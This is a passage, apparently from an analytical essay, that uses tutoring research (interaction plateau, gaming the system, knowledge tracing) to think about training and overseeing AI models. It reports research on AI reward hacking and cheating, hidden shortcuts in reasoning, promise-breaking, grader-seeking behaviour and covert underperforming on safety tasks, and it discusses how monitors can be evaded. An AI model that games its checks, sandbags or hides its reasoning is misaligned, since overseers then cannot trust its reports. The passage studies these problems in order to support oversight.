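| Step-based | answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based | answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Human | answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Substep-based | step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human | step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human | substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

Compared with no tutoring, step-based programs improved learning almost as much as human tutors did, and much more than answer-based programs did. VanLehn concluded that learning improves as feedback gets finer, up to the level of steps, and then levels off. He calls this the interaction plateau.

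The first four rows come from different experiments, with different students, subjects and tests. The figure for answer-based tutoring comes from a 1991 review of 165 studies of older teaching programs. Only two experiments directly compared step-based with answer-based tutoring, and only one found a significant difference. Their average difference of 0.40 is close to the difference between the separate figures, but the evidence that feedback on steps works better than feedback on answers is mostly indirect.

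Substep-based tutoring shows how misleading indirect comparisons can be. Its effect against no tutoring was 0.36 lower than that of step-based tutoring, yet it did slightly better, by 0.16, when the two were compared directly, though none of the eleven differences was significant. Human tutors also outperformed step-based programs by 0.21 in direct comparisons, although their effects against no tutoring differed by only 0.03. Effectiveness may therefore still rise slightly along the plateau.

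### Why the gains might level off

*Interaction plateau*, a reference page from the American learning research centre LearnLab, attributes the levelling-off to how designers choose steps. Good designers put the steps of an exercise close enough together that most students can eventually work out how to get from one to the next. A student who learns that a step is wrong can then correct the reasoning without help, so a conversation about the reasoning adds little. A student who gets feedback only on the answer has to search the whole solution for the error.

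LearnLab describes an experiment with 45 students from the same physics course. Fifteen did their homework in a room with two busy human tutors, 15 used a program that gave feedback on each step, and 15 did ordinary homework. The human tutors and the program both produced much larger gains than ordinary homework, with effect sizes of 1.31 and 1.01, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But both also taught a problem-solving method that the textbook and lectures may not have covered, so some of their advantage over ordinary homework may have come from that method rather than from the feedback.

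In *When is Reading Just as Effective as One-on-One Interactive Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2005) tried to isolate the effect of conversation with a tutor. Students answered questions such as whether a heavy truck or a light car experiences the greater force in a head-on collision. (The forces are equal, but the car accelerates more because it has less mass.) After writing an answer, some students discussed it with an expert tutor, while others read an explanation several paragraphs long. Everyone then read a model answer.

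The first experiment involved 40 students who had already taken college physics. On a multiple-choice test, those who had typed to a tutor averaged 77% and those who had read the explanations averaged 79%, after adjusting for earlier scores. The difference was not significant.

The researchers then used the same materials with 54 students who had never taken college physics. This time, students who read the text averaged 57%, those who typed to the tutor 66%, and those who spoke to the tutor 74%. Speaking with the tutor took about twice as long as reading, but typing took even longer and produced smaller gains, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. In a third experiment, with shorter materials for beginners, tutoring had no significant advantage overall. It did help the students who started with the lowest scores, who averaged 65% with a tutor and 46% with the text.

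Conversation thus seems to help when students cannot follow the explanation on their own. The plateau applies to learners who can already manage the steps. LearnLab adds that it applies only to tasks with several steps, and only when everyone learns the same content from the same exercises.

If the pattern carries over to AI, a capable model should need less detailed feedback than a weak one. But the tutor or the text supplied correct physics in all these experiments, so they do not show what happens when a learner gets feedback on steps from someone who may be wrong about them.

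### Bloom's two standard deviations

The human tutors in VanLehn's review fell far short of Bloom's estimate of two standard deviations. Bloom based that estimate on two students' dissertations, which compared ordinary classes with two groups that used mastery learning, in which pupils have to pass a test on each unit before starting the next. One of those two groups also had tutors.

According to Kulik and Fletcher, mastery learning alone raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations and tutoring added 0.8, which together make the famous figure of 2. Neither of the two dissertations behind that figure tested tutoring without mastery learning. In *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, Olney, D’Mello and colleagues (2025) also estimate the effect of tutoring by subtracting the effect of mastery learning from the combined effect. Using the averages from the two dissertations,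 they get 1.91 − 1.06 = 0.85. This subtraction assumes that the two effects are additive.

The comparison was also uneven, because tutored pupils had to score 90% to move on, while the other mastery group needed only 80%. This may not have mattered much, since a later review found that raising the threshold from 80% to 90% made almost no difference to learning. The tutors were not unusually skilled. They were undergraduates training to be teachers and, according to one dissertation, had a week of preparation.

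The remaining 0.8 is close to VanLehn's 0.79, partly because one of the dissertations is among VanLehn's ten studies. Without that dissertation, VanLehn's figure falls to 0.68. Kulik and Fletcher put the median across five reviews of human tutoring, including VanLehn's, at 0.40. Human tutoring still looks useful, but Bloom's figure is a poor standard for judging tutoring systems.

### What later evaluations found

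Kulik and Fletcher combined 50 controlled evaluations that compared intelligent tutoring systems with conventional teaching. The median effect size was 0.66, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile.

The result depended heavily on the test. In Olney and colleagues' summary, the effect size was 0.73 on tests written by the researchers, 0.45 on tests that mixed their questions with standardised ones, and 0.13 on standardised tests. The researchers' tests probably followed what the program taught more closely. Human tutoring shows a similar drop in a different review, where the effect size for child tutors was 0.84 on researchers' tests and 0.27 on standardised ones.

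Kulik and Fletcher describe a US government review of the Cognitive Tutor algebra course in high schools. The review found only six evaluations good enough to use, and their average effect was very close to zero. So the evidence that tutoring systems improve learning is stronger for the material they teach than for broader achievement. This is also a reason to test a trained AI model on problems that differ from its training problems.

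Olney and colleagues directly compared human tutors with Guru, a program that teaches biology through conversation. Guru uses tactics that the researchers had observed in experienced tutors. It asks questions during a short lecture, has the student write a summary, and then spends the rest of the session mainly on the ideas the summary left out.

The study ran for nine weeks in 2011 with 34 tenth-graders at an American high school. Each week the students covered topics in their ordinary biology class. The following week they spent 35 minutes on one of those topics, alternating between Guru and a human tutor. The topics each student studied without tutoring served as a comparison. The students took tests immediately before and after each session, and another one or two weeks later.

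| | Before the session | Immediately after | One to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics taught by Guru | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Topics taught by human tutors | 43% | 63% | 56% |
| Topics taught only in class | 44% | 49% | 40% |

Students immediately scored 0.71 standard deviations above their own earlier scores with Guru and 0.66 above them with human tutors. After one to two weeks, these gains had shrunk to 0.36 and 0.39. The difference between Guru and the human tutors was not significant at either point.

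Tutoring kept almost all of its advantage over class teaching alone during the next two weeks, although students forgot some of what they had learned. Scores on the untutored topics fell too, so the drop in scores on tutored topics doesn't mean that half the benefit of tutoring disappeared. Compared with the untutored topics, the effect sizes were 0.50 for Guru and 0.44 for human tutors immediately afterwards, and 0.45 and 0.47 later.

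Part of that advantage may come from the extra 35 minutes spent on each tutored topic. The human tutors whom Guru matched were biology students or recent graduates with one day of training, and they taught groups of two to four, while each student had Guru to themselves. Olney and colleagues had hoped to show that expertise in tutoring matters, but their study included neither expert tutors nor a version of Guru that imitated beginners.

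### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers who train a language model with rewards also have to choose between scoring only the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, and scoring each step of the written solution, which is called process supervision.

Suppose a model working on the blimp exercise loses a minus sign and writes −3220 = 250X. It gets X = −12.88, then changes this to 12.88 because a time cannot be negative. Outcome supervision gives the answer full marks, while process supervision penalises the lost sign. If the model instead makes its only mistake in the final division, outcome supervision gives it no credit for the correct steps.

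*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. On primary-school word problems, the two methods produced about the same proportion of wrong final answers, and feedback on answers needed far less labelling. But correct reasoning also required either feedback on steps or a grader that had learned to imitate such feedback. Among solutions with the right answer, the paper's best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

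A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems from mathematics competitions. People labelled about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions. The researchers trained one grader on these labels and another on final answers only, then had each pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the other for 72.4%.

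The two graders were trained on different sets of solutions, so that comparison was uneven, but labels on steps also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. The study tested how well the graders could choose among finished solutions. It did not use their scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

These early results look somewhat like the findings on tutoring, in that feedback on steps was more useful than feedback on answers. The labellers could give feedback on steps because they could tell whether a line of school or competition mathematics was correct. VanLehn pointed out in a 2012 presentation that step-based tutoring depends on experts who can work out the expected steps in advance. A program can check an essay on why the sky is blue for specific ideas about how light scatters. But with an essay on why the blues are popular, it can help only with the mechanics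 of writing, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument. An overseer faces the same difficulty when a model's solution is new.

In 2025, outcome supervision proved much more effective than early results had suggested. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct final answers and for following the required format. Its average score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also reported that it had tried rewarding steps without success, because it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and a model could learn to exploit an automatic grader of steps.

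Feedback on answers alone probably teaches models more than it teaches pupils, because a model can make many more attempts. A pupil who gets a ten-step problem wrong has to find the mistake, and may meet only a few dozen similar problems in a whole course. A model can try each of thousands of problems many times. If solutions that convert the mile to 5,280 feet succeed more often than those that don't, training makes the conversion more likely, even though nobody has marked that step as correct. This doesn't work if the model never reaches the right answer, since no attempt then earns a reward. Outcome supervision also fully rewards a right answer reached by a method the developers would not want.

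Process supervision is still useful in formal mathematics. Unlike most other work, formal mathematics has proof checkers, such as Lean, that can verify every step, so the overseer does not need to follow the proof. The overseer still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what was intended.

### Why written reasoning is not a pupil's working

Models trained in this way usually write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares this to showing one's working and calls it a boon for safety researchers. The comparison is limited because, as the title suggests, the written reasoning doesn't always match what the model thinks.

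The blimp exercise is meant to teach pupils the working, including how to write 8500 − 250X, as well as how to get the answer, 12.88. The designers chose the steps and built a worksheet that requires them. When developers train a model on outcomes, they leave its reasoning mostly unconstrained. It may contain digressions, repetition or several methods, and the overseer has to decide what counts as a step.

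The reasoning does help the model find the answer. Once it has written −3220 = −250X, the next line is easier to predict. On a problem too hard to solve in one step, the model may need to write down some intermediate results to get the answer, and the text is then likely to contain much of what an overseer needs.

But a model produces each piece of text through a large internal calculation, which the text may not describe accurately or fully. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59, and models did not mention hints they had used.

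In VanLehn's scheme, written reasoning therefore belongs with the intermediate steps. Even phrases such as "I should check the units", which often make it read like a record of mental states, are output. A pupil's working has the same limitation in a milder form. The pupil who wrote 2X = 9 and could say only that he had done it in one step had also left most of his thinking unwritten.

Models can also alter what their reasoning contains. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, discusses CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control their written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than all current models, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score makes the absence of a suspicious remark weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though it does not show that the model hides anything.

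### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative even if nobody intends it to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model scores well by exploiting its grader instead of doing the task. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

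During the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng quotes, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. Anyone who monitored only the words would therefore have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

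As a rough estimate, suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from every 100 at the start to 126 at the end. The number the model took silently would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, the model added many silent shortcuts and still mentioned nearly as many as before, but with fewer of the telltale words.

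Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in other models.

The same effect can occur in a classroom. If a teacher takes off marks whenever a pupil writes "I guessed", pupils will stop writing it. Some may also guess less, but the teacher can no longer tell from their written work whether they guessed. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

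Not all feedback on steps is harmful. Correcting −3220 = 250X improves the mathematics. Penalising a model for admitting that it took a shortcut is different, because removing the admission takes away a warning and improves nothing. Even so, a model rewarded for convincing steps might learn to persuade the grader, especially if the grader cannot check the steps.

An overseer may therefore have to choose whether to use the model's reasoning to train it or to find out what it is doing. A human tutor seldom faces this choice as sharply, because correcting a pupil's working is usually the purpose of the lesson.

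### Reading internal activity

An overseer can also try to read the internal activity that produces a model's text. This is a fourth kind of access, which VanLehn's scheme does not include because no tutor can look inside a pupil's head. It can reveal information that appears in neither the answer nor the reasoning. For example, Jobanputra and colleagues could detect a minus sign inside models that left it out of their answers.

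The evidence does not depend on what the model says about itself, but people have to interpret it with methods that are still unreliable. If developers penalised a model whenever an internal detector found signs of a shortcut, the model might learn to evade the detector while still taking the shortcut, much as the model in Google's run stopped using the words.

Tutors who discussed the reasoning behind steps did hardly better than those who responded to the steps alone (the interaction plateau), so there is little reason to expect this access to help a model learn faster. The access may be more useful for checking a model than for teaching it, particularly in cases like the 36.4% of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention.

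## Learners who satisfy the tutor without learning

Pupils take shortcuts too. A Cognitive Tutor's last hint often contains the answer, so a pupil stuck on the blimp exercise can click through the hints without reading them, copy 5,280 and move on. When a question has only a few possible answers, a pupil can try each one until the program accepts it. Tutoring researchers call both habits "gaming the system".

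Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, define gaming as exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help to get right answers and advance, instead of thinking about the material. They distinguish it from cheating, which breaks a rule. A pupil can game the tutor within the rules, for example by asking for six hints in ten seconds.

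### What gaming costs pupils

Baker and colleagues studied 70 pupils, aged about 12 to 14, in five classes that used a tutor for two lessons on drawing scatterplots. The pupils took a test before and after the lessons. Two observers, in separate classes, each watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds, in a fixed order and out of the corner of the eye. They recorded whether the pupil was working, talking about the work, chatting about something else, doing something else alone, inactive or gaming the tutor. They made 563 observations, about eight per pupil.

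Gaming was the only off-task behaviour that correlated significantly with scores on the second test (−0.38, compared with −0.19 for chatting), although the pupils spent only 3% of their time gaming and 11% chatting. The correlation was still −0.34 after controlling for earlier scores and general achievement. If pupils learned less simply because they spent less time on the task, as a common theory held, gaming should have done no more harm than chatting.

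Pupils who gamed also knew less to begin with, so Baker and colleagues compared the frequent gamers with other pupils who had started equally low:

| Pupils | Number | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed more than 10% of the time | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, low first score | 24 | 7% | 68% |

The difference between 44% and 68% is large, but with eight frequent gamers it was only marginally significant. The measure of gaming is also rough. Three percent of 563 observations is about 17 sightings, and 17 pupils gamed at least once, so a pupil could count as a frequent gamer after one or two sightings.

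*Gaming the System*, a retrospective on this research, says that the researchers set out to study off-task behaviour, and that a study designed to test a single hypothesis would not have included gaming at all. They found gaming, the behaviour most closely tied to poor learning, because they had recorded more than they needed to. Gaming is also fairly common. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10% to 40% of pupils game at least some of the time, depending on the system studied.

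### Detecting gaming and responding to it

Observers cannot sit in every classroom, so Baker's group trained programs to detect gaming from the tutor's records. The tutor had logged every answer and hint request, but the observers had noted only how often each pupil gamed, not which logged actions were gaming. The group therefore fitted a model that scored each action, so that each pupil's total score matched how often the observers had seen that pupil gaming.

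The signals included the pupil's speed compared with others on the same step, the number of errors and hint requests the pupil had already made there, the type of answer required, and the student model's estimate of whether the pupil knew the skill. Speed alone is a poor signal, because pupils who know the answer are fast too. A run of quick errors on a step the pupil probably can't do is much more suspicious.

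A detector trained on one class and one lesson might not work on others. Baker, Corbett and colleagues point out in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts* that each group of pupils may develop its own strategies, and that the same behaviour can look quite different in the logs of a lesson with a different interface. Their detector transferred well to new groups of pupils but less well to new lessons. The same researchers later found that training on several lessons at once improved transfer by more than the extra data alone would explain, and a 2008 version worked on both new pupils and new lessons.

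*Detection and Analysis of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in ITS* notes that gaming harms some pupils but not others, and that detectors can learn to tell the two groups apart. This makes sense because a pupil who clicks through the hints on a step they have already mastered loses little by it. Detecting gaming is therefore not enough to show that it harms the pupil.

Designers first tried to make gaming harder by splitting hints into levels, removing the hint that gave the answer, or making pupils wait before the next hint. By 2004, nobody had conclusively shown that these changes helped. Baker and colleagues warned that year of an arms race in which pupils find new ways to game each redesigned tutor, while the changes hinder the majority who use hints properly.

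Cognitive Tutors already had a partial defence. They count a step towards mastery only if the pupil gets it right on the first try, so clicking through hints does not raise the skill meter. But the program eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers move slow pupils on so they don't fall too far behind the class. A patient pupil can therefore still get through the course by clicking through hints.

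*Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, a 2006 paper from Baker's group, tested a different response. It added an animated character, Scooter, that looked displeased when the detector found gaming and then gave extra exercises on the material the pupil had skipped. Pupils gamed less, and those who received many extra exercises learned considerably more than pupils who game usually do. The exercises probably helped more than the displeasure, since they taught what the pupil had missed and made gaming a slower way to finish.

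### Teaching pupils to ask for help

If pupils misuse hints because they have wrong ideas about how to learn, a tutor could correct those ideas directly. Roll, Aleven and colleagues tried this in *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*. An earlier study had found that 30% of pupils' actions were requests for one hint after another, made too quickly for the pupils to read the hints. Roll and colleagues attribute such behaviour to faulty rules, such as "If I don't know the answer => I should guess", or the belief that only weak people ask for help.

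The Help Tutor was a second Cognitive Tutor that ran alongside the geometry tutor. Its rules described good use of help rather than good geometry. When a pupil rushed through the hints, or guessed when a hint would have been wiser, it displayed a message recommending the better action. Two experiments, with 60 and 84 pupils, compared pupils who had this support with pupils who used the ordinary geometry tutor. The second experiment added a classroom lesson on seeking help and practice in judging one's own knowledge.

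Pupils with the support made fewer help-seeking errors and asked less often for the hint that gave the answer. In the month after the second experiment, with the support switched off, they still spent about 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for another, compared with 8 seconds for the other pupils. But they learned no more geometry, and Roll and colleagues call the two groups' test scores a "virtual tie".

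This result suggests that the correlations may not be causal. In the first experiment, pupils who made more help-seeking errors improved less (a correlation of −0.42), much as the pupils who gamed more had done worse on scatterplots. If the errors had caused the poor learning, reducing them should have helped. Roll and colleagues suggest that pupils who don't care about geometry may both misuse hints and learn little, so correcting their use of hints doesn't help them learn. Another explanation they give is that the Help Tutor could check how long a pupil spent on a hint but not what the pupil did with it. Pupils may have learned to wait longer without learning to think about what they read.

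Baker and colleagues had foreseen something like this. They proposed an "effort meter" for teachers to use in grading, which they said would reward pupils for trying to learn, or at least for getting the software to rate them as trying.

### Reward hacking in AI models

Reward hacking is the nearest equivalent in AI models. If a developer asks a model to repair a program and checks the repair with ten test cases, the model can pass by writing code that recognises those ten cases, without repairing anything.

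Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, compares the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

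| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are hard to dismiss. They appear even between models from the same company, so a developer's choices in building each model probably matter a good deal.

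Gray Swan counts both gaming and cheating in Baker's sense, because some of its cases involve a loophole and others a boundary that the agent should not have crossed. The UK government's AI Security Institute instead counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses a language model to search the records of each run, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks that a program can recognise automatically. This makes the count more reliable, but like a bug library, it covers only what somebody thought to include.

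Rejecting a cheat may not be enough to stop it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did, apparently treating it as a worked example. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one, which shows that many agents needed no example.

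### Whether training makes models follow the grader

A model that passes a test honestly and a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will usually behave the same way. They differ only where the grader rewards something the developers don't want. To tell them apart, the examiner has to find a problem on which they give different answers, as with the two subtraction bugs that both give 37 for 50 − 27.

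Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to create such problems. They worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and at OpenAI, and they studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run used rewards to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. For each comparison, the researchers took these steps:

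1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, from an imaginary world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In one version, the grader likes double quotation marks and users like single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
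3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks. If the first copy used them much more, the model was following the grader.

The researchers kept the grader's preference out of the task instructions because a capable model might have recognised a stated preference as a test. They paired the grader with a rival who had a different preference because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party.

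Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these rivals instead, the checkpoints' choices changed little during training. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

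Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise and fail the task or break it and succeed. After reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When it read that the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

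The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not cause the dishonesty. Its responses to them show that it would keep its promise if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but would rarely do so if it believed that only the company's leadership wanted honesty. The early checkpoint's behaviour depended much less on the grader.

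All this describes one company's training run, without the safety training that a released model receives. But there is reason to expect the same elsewhere, because working out what the grader is looking for earns rewards on almost any task. This strategy also makes Gray Swan's results harder to interpret. A low rate of cheating is good news, but it could come from a model that avoids shortcuts or from one that has learned that tests like these penalise them.

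### Saving effort and earning reward

Baker, Roll and colleagues, in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, tested one possible explanation for gaming, that some pupils care more about performing well than about learning. They found no correlation between gaming and a standard measure of such goals. If the explanation had been right, gaming would have had causes similar to those of a model following its grader. Pupils who cared most about performance worked slowly and avoided errors. The pupils who gamed tended to dislike computers and the tutor. Some features of lessons also predict more gaming. One that Baker lists in *Closing the Loop* is a lack of the extra text that designers put into problems to make them interesting.

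Pupils seem to game the tutor mainly to get through work they would rather not do. Training by reward can produce gaming without that motive, because it reinforces any shortcut that passes the check, even one that took more work than an honest solution. The model therefore learns to use the shortcut, which is a different problem from a pupil failing to learn the lesson.

A model rewarded for cheating on tests may also learn to respond more to what it believes about graders. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack their rewards. The training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other, on tasks where there was nothing to cheat at.

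Scooter's extra exercises worked for pupils because they taught the skipped material. Giving a model more exercises with the same faulty check would reward the shortcut more often, so developers have to repair the check first. The Help Tutor's result applies better to models. It trained pupils to show a visible sign of good learning, and they showed it more often without learning more. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning carries the same danger.

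### Learners who choose their errors

Gaming makes right answers less informative, because the learner may not know the material. Wrong answers can also be misleading, because student models treat them as honest mistakes. Knowledge tracing attributes every wrong step to ignorance or an accidental slip. BUGGY's designers assumed that pupils who make consistent errors are doing their best with a faulty procedure.

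These assumptions are sensible in a classroom. A pupil who gets a step wrong on purpose has to do more exercises on it and finishes later, so even a lazy pupil has a reason to answer correctly. The assumptions fail if the learner can gain from appearing weaker than it is, or if its training has made it perform worse in some situations than in others.

Deliberate mistakes can make a tutor underestimate what a pupil knows. With the rates used earlier for the equation-solving rule, a wrong answer lowers the probability that a pupil knows the rule from 0.4 to 0.08, before the allowance for learning. Suppose that pupils who know the rule also deliberately get half their steps wrong. They will then be wrong 55% of the time instead of 10%, and the correct estimate after a wrong answer is 0.31. If they were wrong 80% of the time, as often as pupils who don't know the rule, a wrong answer would be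 no evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 0.4. A tutor that still assumed a slip rate of 10% would estimate 0.08 in both cases.

A more detailed diagnosis doesn't solve the problem. In the BUGGY game, a team that found the simulated pupil's bug could predict every digit of the next answer. But the program also contained the correct subtraction procedure, so a team that concluded the program couldn't subtract would have been wrong, despite having diagnosed its errors perfectly.

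In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had, without disclosing it, done worse work on some tasks described as safety research than on matching tasks described differently. An overseer who had seen only the tasks described as safety research could easily have mistaken the poor results for a lack of skill.

A good way to check whether a model is holding back is to give it the same problem under different descriptions. If its scores differ, the difference can't come from ignorance of the subject. But researchers have to guess which change in description will matter, and equal scores don't prove that the model did its best, since it might have held back on both versions. Another test is to train the model a little further. If that is enough to produce good work, Bowman and colleagues count it as evidence of ability.

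Right answers to problems that are too hard to guess remain the best evidence of what a learner knows, because a learner can hide knowledge much more easily than fake it. An overseer can therefore treat a model's best performance as a lower bound on its ability. This works only if the model couldn't have reached the answer by a shortcut, and to be sure of that, the overseer needs a check that only a real solution can pass.

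## When the learner knows more than the tutor

Suppose the designers of a subtraction tutor never learned to borrow. They write its expert model to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which gives 61 for 83 − 24. A pupil who borrows correctly answers 59, and the program marks this wrong. On 57 − 23, which needs no borrowing, the pupil's answer matches the program's. The program would therefore record that the pupil can do easy subtraction but fails on harder problems.

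The argument from tutoring assumed that the method does not require the tutor to know more than the learner. That assumption matters a great deal for this imaginary tutor, though some parts of the system depend on the tutor's greater knowledge much more than others.

### Which parts need superior knowledge

An overlay model has entries only for the expert's rules. This tutor has no rule for borrowing, so it cannot record that the pupil can borrow. A full skill meter is the highest result possible, and it means that the pupil knows every rule in the tutor. This pupil's meter will stay below full because the program will report that the pupil lacks its rule about smaller and larger digits.

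A bug library can include things the learner does and the expert doesn't, but only as faults. By VanLehn's definition, this pupil's borrowing is a misconception, because the pupil has it and the expert does not. The designers could describe it as a bug in which the pupil adds ten to the top digit and takes one from the next column. That diagnosis would predict every digit of the pupil's answers, so it would pass BUGGY's test even though the pupil's method is correct.

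Step checking needs a standard for each step. Mitrovic, Koedinger and Martin (2003), in *A Comparative Analysis of Cognitive Tutoring and Constraint-Based Modeling*, describe the Cognitive Tutors' treatment of unrecognised steps as "guilty until proven innocent". They accept that such a tutor can reject a correct solution if its designers left out a correct rule. The usual remedy is to try the tutor on students and add the missing rules, but to do this someone has to recognise that the student was right.

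The teaching rules have different requirements for different jobs. VanLehn lists four common uses of a student model: deciding when to move on, offering advice, making up problems and fitting explanations to what the student already understands. Advice and explanations require the tutor to have something to explain. Making up problems is easier, since anyone can ask for the factors of a 50-digit number. But a good problem is just beyond the student's present ability, and if the student is ahead of the tutor, the tutor may not be able to mark the answer.

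Of the tutor's tasks, deciding when the learner should move on takes the least knowledge. Knowledge tracing needs only a mark of right or wrong for each step. The calculation is the same whether the marks come from an expert, an answer key or chance, but the usefulness of the result depends on how reliable the marks are.

### A tutor who is right 70% of the time

Suppose a tutor and a learner each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The tutor is right on 70% of them and the learner on 90%, and their errors are independent, so the learner is no more likely to be wrong where the tutor is wrong. On average, the results are:

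| | Learner right | Learner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor right | 63 | 7 |
| Tutor wrong | 27 | 3 |

The learner and the tutor disagree on 34 of the 100 questions, and the learner is right on 27 of those (79%). If the tutor corrects the learner at every disagreement, the learner ends up giving the tutor's answer to every question, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. A tutor who knew both accuracy figures would do better never to correct the learner.

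A weak tutor should not overrule the learner, but it can still help decide which answers a scarce expert should check. When the tutor and learner agree, they are right on 63 of 66 questions, or 95%. Seven of the learner's ten errors are among the 34 disagreements, so an expert who checked only those would raise the learner's accuracy to 97%. Checking 34 questions at random would find only three or four of the errors.

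The disagreements don't show which of the two is weaker. A tutor who was right 90% of the time and a learner who was right 70% of the time would also disagree on 34 questions. To know whose answer to trust, the tutor needs some questions whose answers are known by other means.

### Knowledge tracing with an unreliable grader

In the earlier example of knowledge tracing, 40 of 100 pupils knew a rule, and one right answer raised the probability that a pupil knew it from 0.4 to 0.75. That calculation assumed perfect marking.

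Now suppose the grader is right only 70% of the time, whether the pupil's answer is right or wrong. Of the 40 pupils who know the rule, 36 answer correctly and four don't. The grader marks about 25 of the 36 and one of the four "correct", or 26.4 pupils on average. Of the 60 who don't know the rule, 12 guess right and 48 answer wrongly. The grader marks about eight of the 12 and 14 of the 48 "correct", or 22.8 on average. The probability that a pupil marked "correct" knows the rule is therefore 26.4/49.2, or 0.54. For a pupil marked "wrong", it is 0.27, compared with 0.08 under perfect marking.

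Each mark still carries some information, so a tutor can make up for less accurate marks by collecting more of them. With the same allowance for learning as before, a pupil needs five "correct" marks in a row to reach the mastery threshold of 0.95, compared with two when marking is perfect. But a pupil who knows the rule now gets a "correct" mark only 66% of the time, and would get five in a row about one time in eight. A tutor designed as if its marking were perfect would let a pupil move on after two "correct" marks, when the probability that the pupil knew the rule was only 0.77.

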